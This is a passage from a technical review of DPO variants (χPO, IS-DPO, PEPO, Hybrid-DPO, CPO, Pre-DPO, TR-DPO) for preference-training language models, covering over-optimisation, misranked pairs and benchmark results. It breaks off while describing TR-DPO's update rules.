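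The hardest assumption to satisfy seems to be that the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by a limited amount under every policy the network can express. To support this assumption, χPO clips the difference between the two implicit rewards in a pair to at most twice the largest possible reward. A pair beyond that limit stops contributing to the gradient.

Clipping affects only the pairs in the dataset, whereas the assumption applies to every response. If the data compare only A and B, the ratio for C appears in neither the χPO loss nor the DPO loss. The protection for C comes from the assumed limit on the policies and from having enough pairs sampled from the reference model, not from the new loss alone.

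The formula also suggests that χPO's advantage over DPO depends partly on the chosen responses gaining probability during training. At β = 0.005, DPO needs a relative margin of 1,000 to reduce the loss to 0.007. χPO reaches the same loss if the chosen response becomes about 1,000 times as likely and the rejected one does not change, which is a relative margin of only 6.9. But if both responses lose a lot of probability, their ratios are close to zero, so the extra terms almost vanish and χPO behaves like DPO.

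### How χPO performed

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO by using each method to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. They kept all other settings the same, and GPT-4o judged the final models. The table gives win rates averaged over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
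| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At DPO's usual setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between DPO and χPO is well within the variation between seeds. χPO does better when β is low or training is longer. It also stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β. The best results of the two methods are almost equal, so χPO mainly makes choosing settings less risky. It did not entirely prevent over-optimisation, since its win rate fell to 48% after four epochs at β = 0.05.

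### Adding a supervised loss

Another way to introduce pessimism is to keep the DPO loss and add a supervised loss that makes good responses more likely. Developers were doing this before they had a theory of why it might help. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) supplied one in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* and called the combined method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

The analysis starts from a contest between a policy and an adversary. The adversary picks a reward function that fits the labels reasonably well but scores the policy as low as possible relative to some baseline responses. The policy then maximises this reward minus a KL penalty. A response that looks good only because the labels don't cover it is a poor choice for the policy, because the adversary can give it a low reward.

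The contest simplifies if the adversary moves first. For any reward r, the best policy is π_r, and the maximum of the penalised objective is β log Z. The adversary therefore minimises its error on the labels plus

β log Z − (average reward of the baseline responses).

This expression equals −β times the average of log(π_r/π_ref) over the baseline responses, by the formula that links rewards to policies. Because the reference model is fixed, minimising it means making the baseline responses more likely under π_r, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The error on the labels becomes the usual DPO loss.

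If the baseline consists of the chosen responses, the supervised loss is −log π(y_w|x). When the only label puts A above B, (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) are both optimal under the DPO loss, but adding the supervised term makes (1, 0, 0) the only optimum. Liu and colleagues point out that β only scales the gradient for a pair, while the supervised term also changes its direction.

However, the supervised term does not keep the policy near the reference model. It would remove C just as completely if C were an excellent response. HyPO's reverse KL penalty would instead keep the reference model's ratio of A to C. A supervised loss on the reference model's own responses, like the forward KL term in EXPO, would also leave C some probability.

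The theory assumes that the labelled data cover the baseline responses and the comparison policy. It also relies on swapping the order in which the policy and the adversary move, which requires a convexity condition that neural networks do not meet. Huang and colleagues proved that, without such a condition, DPO with a supervised term has no single-policy guarantee and fails on their four-response example.

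The experimental evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of the Zephyr chat model and reported better results than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, and a smaller fall in the probability of the chosen responses. But the supervised term did not prevent over-optimisation at β = 0.01 in the summarisation experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

### Reweighting the pairs

Nguyen and colleagues start from the finding that the regularisation in the DPO loss matches reverse KL only when the pairs are fresh samples from the current policy. Their method, importance-sampled DPO (IS-DPO), keeps the old pairs but weights each one by how much more or less likely the current policy is to write it. The weight on a pair is

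w = [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

If the pairs come from the reference model and the weights are exact, the weighted loss on average equals the loss on pairs sampled from the current policy. The method therefore estimates online DPO without generating new text.

Products of probability ratios can become very large, so Nguyen and colleagues cap the weight at a constant. Their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the constant, which would set a lower limit, but their description makes clear that they mean an upper limit. A cap whose logarithm is 1 worked best, with a win rate of about 92% in the summarisation task.

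IS-DPO works mostly by stopping training on pairs whose responses the policy is now much less likely to generate than the reference model is. Suppose that at β = 0.01 the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 5 and the rejected one's by 15. The relative margin is 10, and DPO's gradient weight for the pair is still 95% of its initial value. The IS-DPO weight is e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths, so the pair has almost no influence on training. In the experiments, the average ratio of policy to reference probability fell during training, and fewer pairs affected the policy as training continued.

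IS-DPO does not detect bad responses outside the data. A response with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ will never appear in the dataset, so the weights cannot be used to tell whether the policy has started to generate it. IS-DPO stops the process that moves probability to such responses, but it does not move back probability that has already shifted.

At β = 0.01, IS-DPO's reverse KL levelled off at about 30, and its win rate kept improving or stayed flat. χPO also resisted over-optimisation at this value, unlike the supervised term and a length penalty. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods and achieved a higher win rate, so it does not simply keep the policy closer to the reference than DPO does.

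Nguyen and colleagues also compared the methods with β = 0.05 and one epoch of training, where over-optimisation is less of a risk. The table's first two columns give win rates against the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, and the last two give benchmark results after training on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Dialogues, judged by a reward model (%) | Dialogues, judged by GPT-4 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
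|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| χPO | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

On the dialogues, GPT-4 preferred plain DPO to both the supervised loss and χPO. The differences on AlpacaEval 2 are close to the sampling error of about 0.8 points expected with 805 prompts. A stronger penalty can therefore reduce quality somewhat when DPO's settings are already reasonable.

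### Using disagreement between models

χPO treats a response as uncertain when the reference model seldom writes it. That makes sense if the reference model generated the data, but many datasets come from elsewhere. UltraFeedback contains responses from a range of models, including GPT-4. A smaller model may give a GPT-4 answer a tiny probability even when the data contain many similar answers with reliable labels.

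*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) instead measures uncertainty by the disagreement between several models. Its method, PEPO, divides the pairs into separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The policies share a frozen language model and differ only in the adapter weights that LoRA adds. To generate a response, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each possible response, rescales these probabilities to sum to one, and samples from them.

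Suppose two policies give responses A, B and C probabilities of (0.50, 0.05, 0.45) and (0.85, 0.08, 0.07). Leaving aside a correction that puts their implicit rewards on a common scale, PEPO takes the smaller probability for each response, which gives (0.50, 0.05, 0.07), and rescales the result to (0.81, 0.08, 0.11). C loses most of the probability that the first policy gave it because the second policy gave it only 0.07. This works whether C is common or rare under the reference model, so PEPO can be used without knowing how the responses in the data were produced.

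The sum needed for rescaling is infeasible to compute over whole responses. PEPO avoids computing it by using rejection sampling. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the response's lowest probability under any of the policies, divided by its probability under the policy that proposed it. If the first policy above proposes A or B, PEPO always accepts, but it accepts C with probability 0.07/0.45, or about 16%, and otherwise draws again. A faster version takes the minimum for each token and rescales over the vocabulary.

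A small experiment with three responses illustrates PEPO's advantage over χPO. The best response made up 93% of the data, but the reference model gave it a probability of only 0.00025. χPO treated that response's high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse one. DPO also failed, because it overrated the two responses that were rare in the data. PEPO found the best response once it had enough data. When the reference model matched the data, both χPO and PEPO beat DPO.

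PEPO also has a single-policy guarantee, but only for problems with a limited number of prompts and responses that share no structure. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses, which makes it impractical for a language model. The theory also requires training an impractical number of policies. Even for one prompt with three responses, 95% confidence takes 19 policies, whereas the language-model experiments used two to four. χPO's guarantee covers neural networks but assumes that the reference model generated the data. Finding a method whose guarantee covers neural networks without this assumption remains an open problem.

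### Results and costs of PEPO

Barla and colleagues trained four language models on UltraFeedback, three with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Llama-3-70B judged their answers to AlpacaEval 2 prompts against the starting model's answers. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off given enough policies, which meant two for the 7B models and three for Llama. More than two made the 7B results worse because each policy then trained on less data. PEPO also performed well at 34B.

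The table compares PEPO with two other pessimistic methods, each at its best epoch.

| Model | PEPO, token by token (%) | χPO (%) | DPO with supervised loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The gaps are larger than the standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points, but all runs used the same seed, so those errors do not include variation between training runs. Some of the gain may come simply from combining models. One version of PEPO subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average of the policies' probabilities. The theory requires a multiple of at least 1 for two or more policies, but 0.1 worked better in practice, which makes that version close to a plain average.

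Training several policies takes little extra compute in total because each uses only part of the data. With four policies on four GPUs, an epoch for Llama took 0.9 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for a single policy on one GPU. Each adapter increases the parameter count by only about 0.5–1.5%.

Generation with PEPO takes more compute because every policy must process each token. The token-by-token version took about 1.25 hours on one A100 GPU to answer and score the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Exact rejection sampling took about 80 hours, because the policies' predictions differed more as training continued and most proposals were rejected. PEPO also produces several adapters instead of a single model, so it suits the last stage of training but not an earlier one.

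*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how uncertain the preferences themselves are. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that calibrates a model on held-out labels, to find a range of plausible reward differences for each comparison, then trains the policy for the least favourable case in that range. If the plausible preference probabilities run from 0.6 to 0.9, the policy is trained towards 0.6, and if the range includes 0.5, it keeps the reference model's ratio.

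The main reported gain is that, on rankings of six responses, the method's sets of plausible rankings were 2.78% smaller than DPO's at the same level of confidence, with almost identical accuracy on pairs (66.6% against 66.5%). This gain does not concern over-optimisation. The analysis also includes a proof that the caution can leave a lasting bias, however many unlabelled comparisons the policy trains on.

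### Stronger penalties and the preservation test

χPO still belongs to the general family of losses that Hu and colleagues studied. Its function μ(u) = u + log u always increases with u, and its clipped logistic loss falls and then stays flat, so both meet the conditions of the preservation theorem. χPO therefore cannot leave every good prompt unchanged while improving a bad one with the same preference probability.

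The two prompts from the preservation test confirm this. The table gives the optimal policies at β = 1.

| | Ideal policy | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.71, 0.25, 0.04 |
| Bad prompt | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.67, 0.11, 0.22 | 0.64, 0.15, 0.21 |

χPO moves less than DPO at the same β, but in the same direction. On the bad prompt it also keeps the mistaken 3:1 ratio, because equal rewards still lead to equal values of u. Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to regularisation that applies uniformly to all prompts. The chi-squared term makes the penalty stronger everywhere without making it depend on whether the reference model was right.

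IS-DPO and PEPO have the same difficulty, although they fall outside the family. Every IS-DPO weight is 1 at the start of training, so its first step on a good prompt is the same as DPO's. With plenty of data, PEPO's policies all agree, so taking their minimum changes nothing. Pessimism corrects for too little evidence about a response, but the preservation test assumes the preferences are known exactly.

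## Pairs the reference model ranks wrongly

Penalising the policy for moving away from the reference model makes sense when the reference model ranks responses correctly. On a misranked pair, where the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability, staying close preserves the error. Several papers argue that DPO stops correcting such errors too early.

### A push that fades too soon

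The weight σ(−βΔ) in the DPO gradient shrinks as the relative margin Δ grows, and Δ can be large while the policy still favours the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has risen to −1. Δ is then 2, and the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, although the policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one.

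Most developers use a much smaller β. At β = 0.1, the weight in this example is 0.45, only slightly lower than at the start. The margins would have to be ten times larger, with the reference model at −30 and the policy at −10, for the weight to fall to 0.12.

Whole responses do have margins of that size. Yang and colleagues measured the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback pairs and found a standard deviation of 47. For a pair with a reference margin of −47 and β = 0.1, the gradient weight has fallen to 0.009 when the policy assigns the two responses equal probability. At β = 0.01, it is still 0.38. Premature satisfaction is therefore a serious obstacle at the upper end of the usual range of β and a mild one at the lower end.

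### How common misranked pairs are

Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on the UltraFeedback training set for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, a supervised fine-tuned one, and one further trained with the reference-free method SimPO. The stronger versions misranked fewer pairs, but even the SimPO model misranked about 45%.

Much of this misranking is due to length, because longer responses are less probable and chosen responses are usually longer than rejected ones. A model can therefore rank a pair wrongly without having learned anything wrong about quality.

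*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, by Chen, Malladi and colleagues, separates the two effects. It measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs on which a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models it tested scored below 60% on common datasets. The table gives results on the AlpacaFarm validation set, with and without dividing log-probabilities by response length. The "ideal" columns show the median result, over a range of β, that exact training on the raters' true preferences would achieve.

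| Model | Accuracy (%) | Ideal (%) | Accuracy, length-normalised (%) | Ideal, length-normalised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40 | 93 | 54 | 73 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40 | 99 | 53 | 97 |

Length normalisation raises accuracy by 11 to 14 points, but only to slightly better than guessing.

The ideal accuracies are high because, at β = 0.1, when four in five raters prefer a response, the optimum of the objective multiplies the reference model's odds of that response over the other by about a million, which is enough to correct most ranking mistakes. The optimum therefore cannot explain accuracies near 40%. DPO's loss cannot fully explain them either, because Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat were trained with RLHF and did no better.

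### Why training rarely reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues then followed individual pairs through DPO training. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues, with three random seeds each. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but mainly because the policy widened its margins on pairs it already ranked correctly. When validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the policy had begun to overfit.

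They also worked out how low the loss on a pair must be for the policy to rank it correctly. If the reference margin is −c, the ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at most −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69 and must fall to 0.31 for a reference margin of −10 and to 0.007 for one of −50. An average loss of 0.5 can therefore look like progress while the policy still misranks most of the pairs that the reference model misranked.

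The reference model is enough to identify the difficult pairs, since c is known before training. Chen and colleagues inspected some of these pairs and found that they were much longer than the easy ones and generally had more ambiguous labels. Any method that pushes harder on these pairs therefore relies more on ambiguous labels.

### Hybrid-DPO

Yuan and colleagues propose using the reference margin only when it is positive. Their loss is

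−log σ( β[policy margin − max(0, reference margin)] ).

The method is called Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO, but it is unrelated to the method of the same abbreviation that adds a sampled KL penalty. On pairs that the reference model ranks correctly, the loss is the same as DPO's. On misranked pairs, it treats the reference model as neutral, so the gradient weight stays high until the policy itself favours the chosen response. The table shows the gradient weights for a pair with a reference margin of −47.

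| | DPO, at the start | DPO, policy margin 0 | Hybrid-DPO, at the start | Hybrid-DPO, policy margin 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Hybrid-DPO therefore also changes each pair's weight. At β = 0.1, a badly misranked pair starts with twice the weight of a correctly ranked one.

When a pair has several labels, the clipping changes the reference margin only for labels that favour the response the reference model ranks lower. A label for the other response swaps "chosen" and "rejected", so a reference margin of −3 becomes +3 and is left unclipped. With this pair, if β = 1 and 88% of labellers favour the lower-ranked response, the best policy margin is about 1.9 under Hybrid-DPO and −1 under DPO. If the labels split evenly, the Hybrid-DPO optimum is half the reference margin for any β. On the bad prompt of the preservation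 test, labellers liked two responses equally, but DPO kept the reference model's mistaken 3:1 ratio. Hybrid-DPO trained on that pair alone would reduce the ratio to 1.7:1.

Even with the clipping, if the reference model strongly favours the less popular response, Hybrid-DPO's optimum follows the majority only when it exceeds about two to one. Below that ratio, the optimum favours the less popular response because the labels preferring it carry the full reference margin.

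### What Hybrid-DPO achieved

In the cleanest test, Yuan and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and with the simplest form of Hybrid-DPO, each for one epoch at β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Hybrid-DPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, Hybrid-DPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons. Training took about as long with either loss.

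This is good evidence that the clipping helps, although at β = 0.01 it changes the gradient weights only moderately. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 24.3% to 26.1%, while Hybrid-DPO reached 28.8%.

For its headline results, the paper makes two more changes. It uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and subtracts a further 10 from every relative margin, which it calls a "home advantage". The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

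| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | Hybrid-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| | Arena-Hard | 7.9 | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| | Arena-Hard | 15.4 | 20.5 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| | Arena-Hard | 23.0 | 30.1 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
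| | Arena-Hard | 31.5 | 32.1 | 35.2 |

Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. That figure is the average of twelve ratios, including some for raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates. The largest ratios come from low starting points, such as the rise from 7.9% to 13.9%. The average absolute gain is about 9 percentage points.

In the Llama-3 ablations, the full recipe beats DPO by 8.9 points, averaged over four AlpacaEval 2 figures. Removing the home advantage reduces this gain by 1.5 points, removing the better reference model reduces it by 4.1, and removing both reduces it by 4.2. The clipping alone therefore accounts for slightly more than half the gain. The ablations do not include ordinary DPO with the SimPO-trained reference, so how much that model would have helped without the clipping is unknown.

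The full recipe also beat DPO with a different dataset (HelpSteer2), a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model and Qwen-2.5-7B. Its average score over six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was generally as good as DPO's. But all four main models scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after Hybrid-DPO training than before. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.8% to 70.3%, compared with 73.5% after DPO.

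### Do DPO and RLHF part company here?

Yang and colleagues give a more fundamental diagnosis. In their view, as mentioned earlier, DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the KL-penalised optimum favours the chosen response in every pair, which requires

reference margin > −(reward gap)/β,

where the reward gap is the chosen response's true reward minus the rejected one's. When this condition fails, they argue, DPO can become trapped in an "undesirable solution space" of policies whose margin lies between the reference margin and zero. Such a policy has improved on the reference model but still favours the rejected response.

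To test the claim, let β = 1, the reference margin be −3 and the reward gap be 2, which violates the condition. The optimum of the penalised objective has a policy margin of −3 + 2 = −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 2 means 88% of labels favour the chosen response. The table gives the DPO loss at several policy margins.

| Policy margin | Loss on labels for the chosen response | Loss on contrary labels | Average loss |
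|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.201 | 1.701 | 0.380 |
| −1 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.365 |
| −0.5 | 0.079 | 2.579 | 0.377 |
| 0 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.406 |

The average loss is lowest at a margin of −1, the same as for RLHF. Both methods end in the undesirable region because the penalty outweighs the labels at this β.

Yang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the two halves of their proof assume different labels. They use labels in their true proportions to show that the condition is sufficient, but count only the labels for the chosen response to show that it is necessary. In that second half, they raise the policy margin slightly above the penalised optimum, and the loss on those labels keeps falling as the margin grows. But if all the labels agree, the DPO loss has no finite minimum even when the reference margin is +3. The equivalence then fails on correctly ranked pairs too, so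 the reference margin does not determine where it fails.

In their appendix, they accept that RLHF also favours the rejected response in such cases, but they defend it by arguing that its trade-off is visible and a developer can fix it by lowering β or improving the reward model. Lowering β works for DPO as well. At β = 0.5, the optimum in the example has a margin of −3 + 4 = +1 under either method. However, lowering β also weakens the penalty on every other pair.

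Finite data and limited training do create differences between the methods. With one label per pair, the DPO loss does not hold the margin at −1, so whether the margin crosses zero depends on when training stops. A badly misranked pair starts further below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the margin rises. Training can therefore end before DPO makes a correction that the penalised objective requires.

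How often the penalty causes a wrong ranking depends on the size of the rewards. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, so the average gap was 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that would mean labellers preferred the chosen response 50.5% of the time. If four in five preferred it, the reward gap would add about 14 to the margin instead of 0.20, and roughly a third of pairs would violate the condition, assuming normally distributed reference margins. Chen and colleagues' estimates, which use raters' actual votes on a different dataset, imply far fewer violations, between 1% and 7% at the median β without length normalisation. Most of the failures they observed therefore come from incomplete training.

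### Constrained Preference Optimization

Although the proof does not hold up, Yang and colleagues' proposed correction can still be useful. Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO) adds γ times the average policy margin to the penalised objective, so the policy earns credit for favouring chosen responses directly. The exact solution involves the unknown optimal probabilities. Replacing these with the reference model's gives the loss

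−log σ( βΔ − γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

The extra term raises the target margin, especially when the reference model gives either response a low probability. If the reference probabilities are 0.04 and 0.8, the reference margin is −3 and the bracket equals 26. With a reward gap of 2 and β = 1, as in the example, γ = 0.04 is then just enough to make the target margin positive.

The formula is hard to apply literally to whole responses. If each response has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the extra term is about 10³⁰ times γ. The gradient weight would then be 1 for every pair throughout training, so changing γ would make no difference. γ did matter in the experiments, which presumably used a rescaled version. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues describe a constant margin as the most practical form.

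The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback responses labelled by the ArmoRM reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates were 26.6% for CPO, 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. These differences are within the sampling error for 805 prompts. On Arena-Hard, the win rates were 32.6% for CPO, 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals for CPO and SimPO overlap, while those for CPO and DPO narrowly do not.

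In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from part of the data. They then trained with DPO and CPO on the remaining pairs, keeping the original labels.

| Share of data used to spoil the reference model | Pairs violating the condition (%) | DPO, length-controlled (%) | CPO, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
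| 20% | 52.9 | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 30% | 56.8 | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| 40% | 60.0 | 16.0 | 24.3 |

During training, the share of pairs in the undesirable region rose from zero and then fell as policy margins crossed zero, and it fell much faster under CPO. This is the best evidence that a larger target helps when the reference model is poor. CPO's score also dropped with the poor reference model, from the 34.0% the same judge gave it with the original one. Yang and colleagues did not report that judge's score for DPO with the original model, or whether a smaller β would have let DPO recover.

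They also proposed a version with a hard constraint, which requires the policy margin on every pair to be at least γ. The reward gap is unknown, so they set it to zero when calculating how much correction a pair needs. The resulting loss replaces the reference margin with a smooth approximation of max(γ, reference margin), making it algebraically the same as the smooth version of Hybrid-DPO. Yang and colleagues did not test this loss, but they did test DPO with the reference margin clipped at zero, which reached 23.9% against CPO's 34.0%. This need not contradict Yuan and colleagues, who compared clipped DPO with standard DPO, because Yang and colleagues did not include standard DPO in their test.

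### When the reference model is right

A pair that the reference model appears to misrank may instead be mislabelled. Suppose the reference model correctly favours one response by a margin of 30, a labeller picks the other by mistake, and β is 0.1. The DPO gradient weight falls to 0.05 by the time the policy no longer favours the better response, whereas the Hybrid-DPO weight starts at 0.95 and is still 0.5 at that point. The fading that Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction therefore protects the policy when the label is wrong, but the loss is the same whether the error is in the label or the reference model. They acknowledge that their method may amplify label noise.

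How useful clipping is depends on how accurately the reference model ranks pairs. If the labels are right on 80% of pairs, the reference model is right on 55%, and their errors are independent, then the label is right on 77% of the pairs where they disagree. If the reference model is also right on 80% of pairs, that figure falls to 50%. Clipping therefore becomes harder to justify as the reference model improves.

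*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) bears on whether difficult pairs deserve more weight. It sorted pairs by their validation loss and reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. This brought only marginal gains, so most of those labels were probably not simple mistakes. But training on a selected half of the data, matched to what the model could learn, beat all the baselines on three benchmarks. Larger models benefited from a larger share of difficult pairs. So even a correct label can be of little use to a model that lacks the capacity to learn from it.

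*FocalPO* (2025) reweights the DPO loss according to whether the implicit reward ranks a pair correctly. It did better than DPO when it gave more weight to correctly ranked pairs, and worse when it gave more weight to incorrectly ranked ones. Because the implicit reward measures change relative to the reference model, this result conflicts with Hybrid-DPO less than it seems to. In Yuan and colleagues' example, where the policy margin has risen from −3 to −1, FocalPO would count the pair as correct and, like Hybrid-DPO, favour it. The two methods disagree mainly about pairs whose margin has not risen.

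Better rankings do not guarantee better answers either. A ranking compares two given responses, but a language model generating its own text is usually extremely unlikely to produce either one. When Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia 2.8B through DPO training, its ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting point, the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy and the loss on test pairs kept improving.

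## Updating or removing the reference model

Clipping changes how the loss uses the reference margin on some pairs but leaves the reference model unchanged. A developer can also choose a better reference model, update it during training or leave it out of the loss.

### Choosing a different reference model

Most DPO runs use the starting model as the reference. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) first tested how strong the penalty should be in this standard setting. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback for three epochs and chose a checkpoint by validation loss. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

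| β | Mistral-7B (%) | Tulu-2-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate text |

Both models performed best at a β well below the 0.1 their developers had used, but got worse when β was lowered slightly further. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.005, the share of validation pairs that the Mistral policy ranked correctly rose from 50% to 70%, so rankings were still improving after the answers had begun to deteriorate. A small β also drastically changed the probabilities of a few tokens. The end-of-response token lost the most probability, and answers grew longer.

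Liu and colleagues then kept the same starting models but used stronger models as the reference. The table gives the best result for each combination and the β that produced it.

| Reference model | Mistral-7B (%) | Tulu-2-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 16.3 (β = 0.01) | 10.5 (β = 0.02) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.3 (β = 1) | 7.9 (β = 1) |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.4 (β = 0.01) | 11.2 (β = 1) |

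A stronger reference model may help only when it resembles the model being trained. Mistral-7B improved most with a reference from the same base model, and Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2, did slightly better with a Llama reference. The evidence covers only four combinations of model and reference, and the improvement for Tulu 2 is within sampling error.

The high β in the successful cases suggests that the policy was learning to copy the stronger reference model's margins, which is a form of distillation. Suppose the policy starts with a margin of −20 on a pair and the reference margin is 10. At β = 1, the loss pushes the policy margin up at nearly full strength until it gets close to 10, and then almost stops. The policy therefore ends up near the reference margin, and the label matters mainly for deciding which response counts as chosen. Mistral-7B did not surpass its reference model,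 which scored 20.6% on the same benchmark, so a developer who already has such a model could simply use it.

### The reference model as a weight on each pair

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gets a stronger reference without an outside model. It trains the starting model with DPO or SimPO, then trains a fresh copy of the starting model with DPO on the same data, using the model from the first run as the reference.

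Pre-DPO describes the reference model as a "data weight adjuster". In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a gradient weight of one half. When the reference is a model trained in an earlier run, the weights differ between pairs from the first step. Suppose β = 0.05, and the first run widened the margin by 40 on one pair and narrowed it by 10 on another. The second run then starts with a weight of 0.88 on the first pair and 0.38 on the second. This gives more weight to pairs the model learned in the first run, which fits the evidence from data selection that overly difficult pairs can do harm. Hybrid-DPO instead gives extra weight to pairs the reference model ranks wrongly.

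With ideal labels and exact training, Pre-DPO would be equivalent to DPO with a smaller β. The first run multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β₁) and the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β₂), so together they equal one run whose 1/β is 1/β₁ + 1/β₂. In the running example, two runs at β = 1 give (0.79, 0.20, 0.01), which is also DPO's optimum at β = 0.5. For the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, the best β was 0.005 for DPO and 0.05 for the second run, which combine to 0.0045. This is almost the same penalty as in the first run alone, so any gain must come from the path training takes, including the weights.

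Pre-DPO takes about twice as much training as DPO, so Pan and colleagues also ran DPO for two epochs. On AlpacaEval 2, the base model's length-controlled win rate was 11.0% with two epochs of DPO and 12.5% with Pre-DPO. For the instruction-tuned version, the rates were 35.2% and 39.3%. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain Pre-DPO's higher win rates.

Another test, on Qwen2.5-3B, gives less support to the idea that the reference must have seen the same pairs. Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback in half. On one half, DPO scored 11.6%, Pre-DPO with a reference trained on the other half scored 12.9%, and Pre-DPO with a reference trained on the same half scored 13.9%. With the halves swapped, the scores were nearly equal, at 13.9%, 13.8% and 14.1%.

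### Moving the reference model during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference model while training continues. Their method, TR-DPO, takes its name from trust-region optimisation, which limits how far each stage of training can go. It has two versions:

- A hard update copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps.
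- A soft update replaces the reference model's parameters after every step with α times the policy's parameters plus 1 − α times its own.

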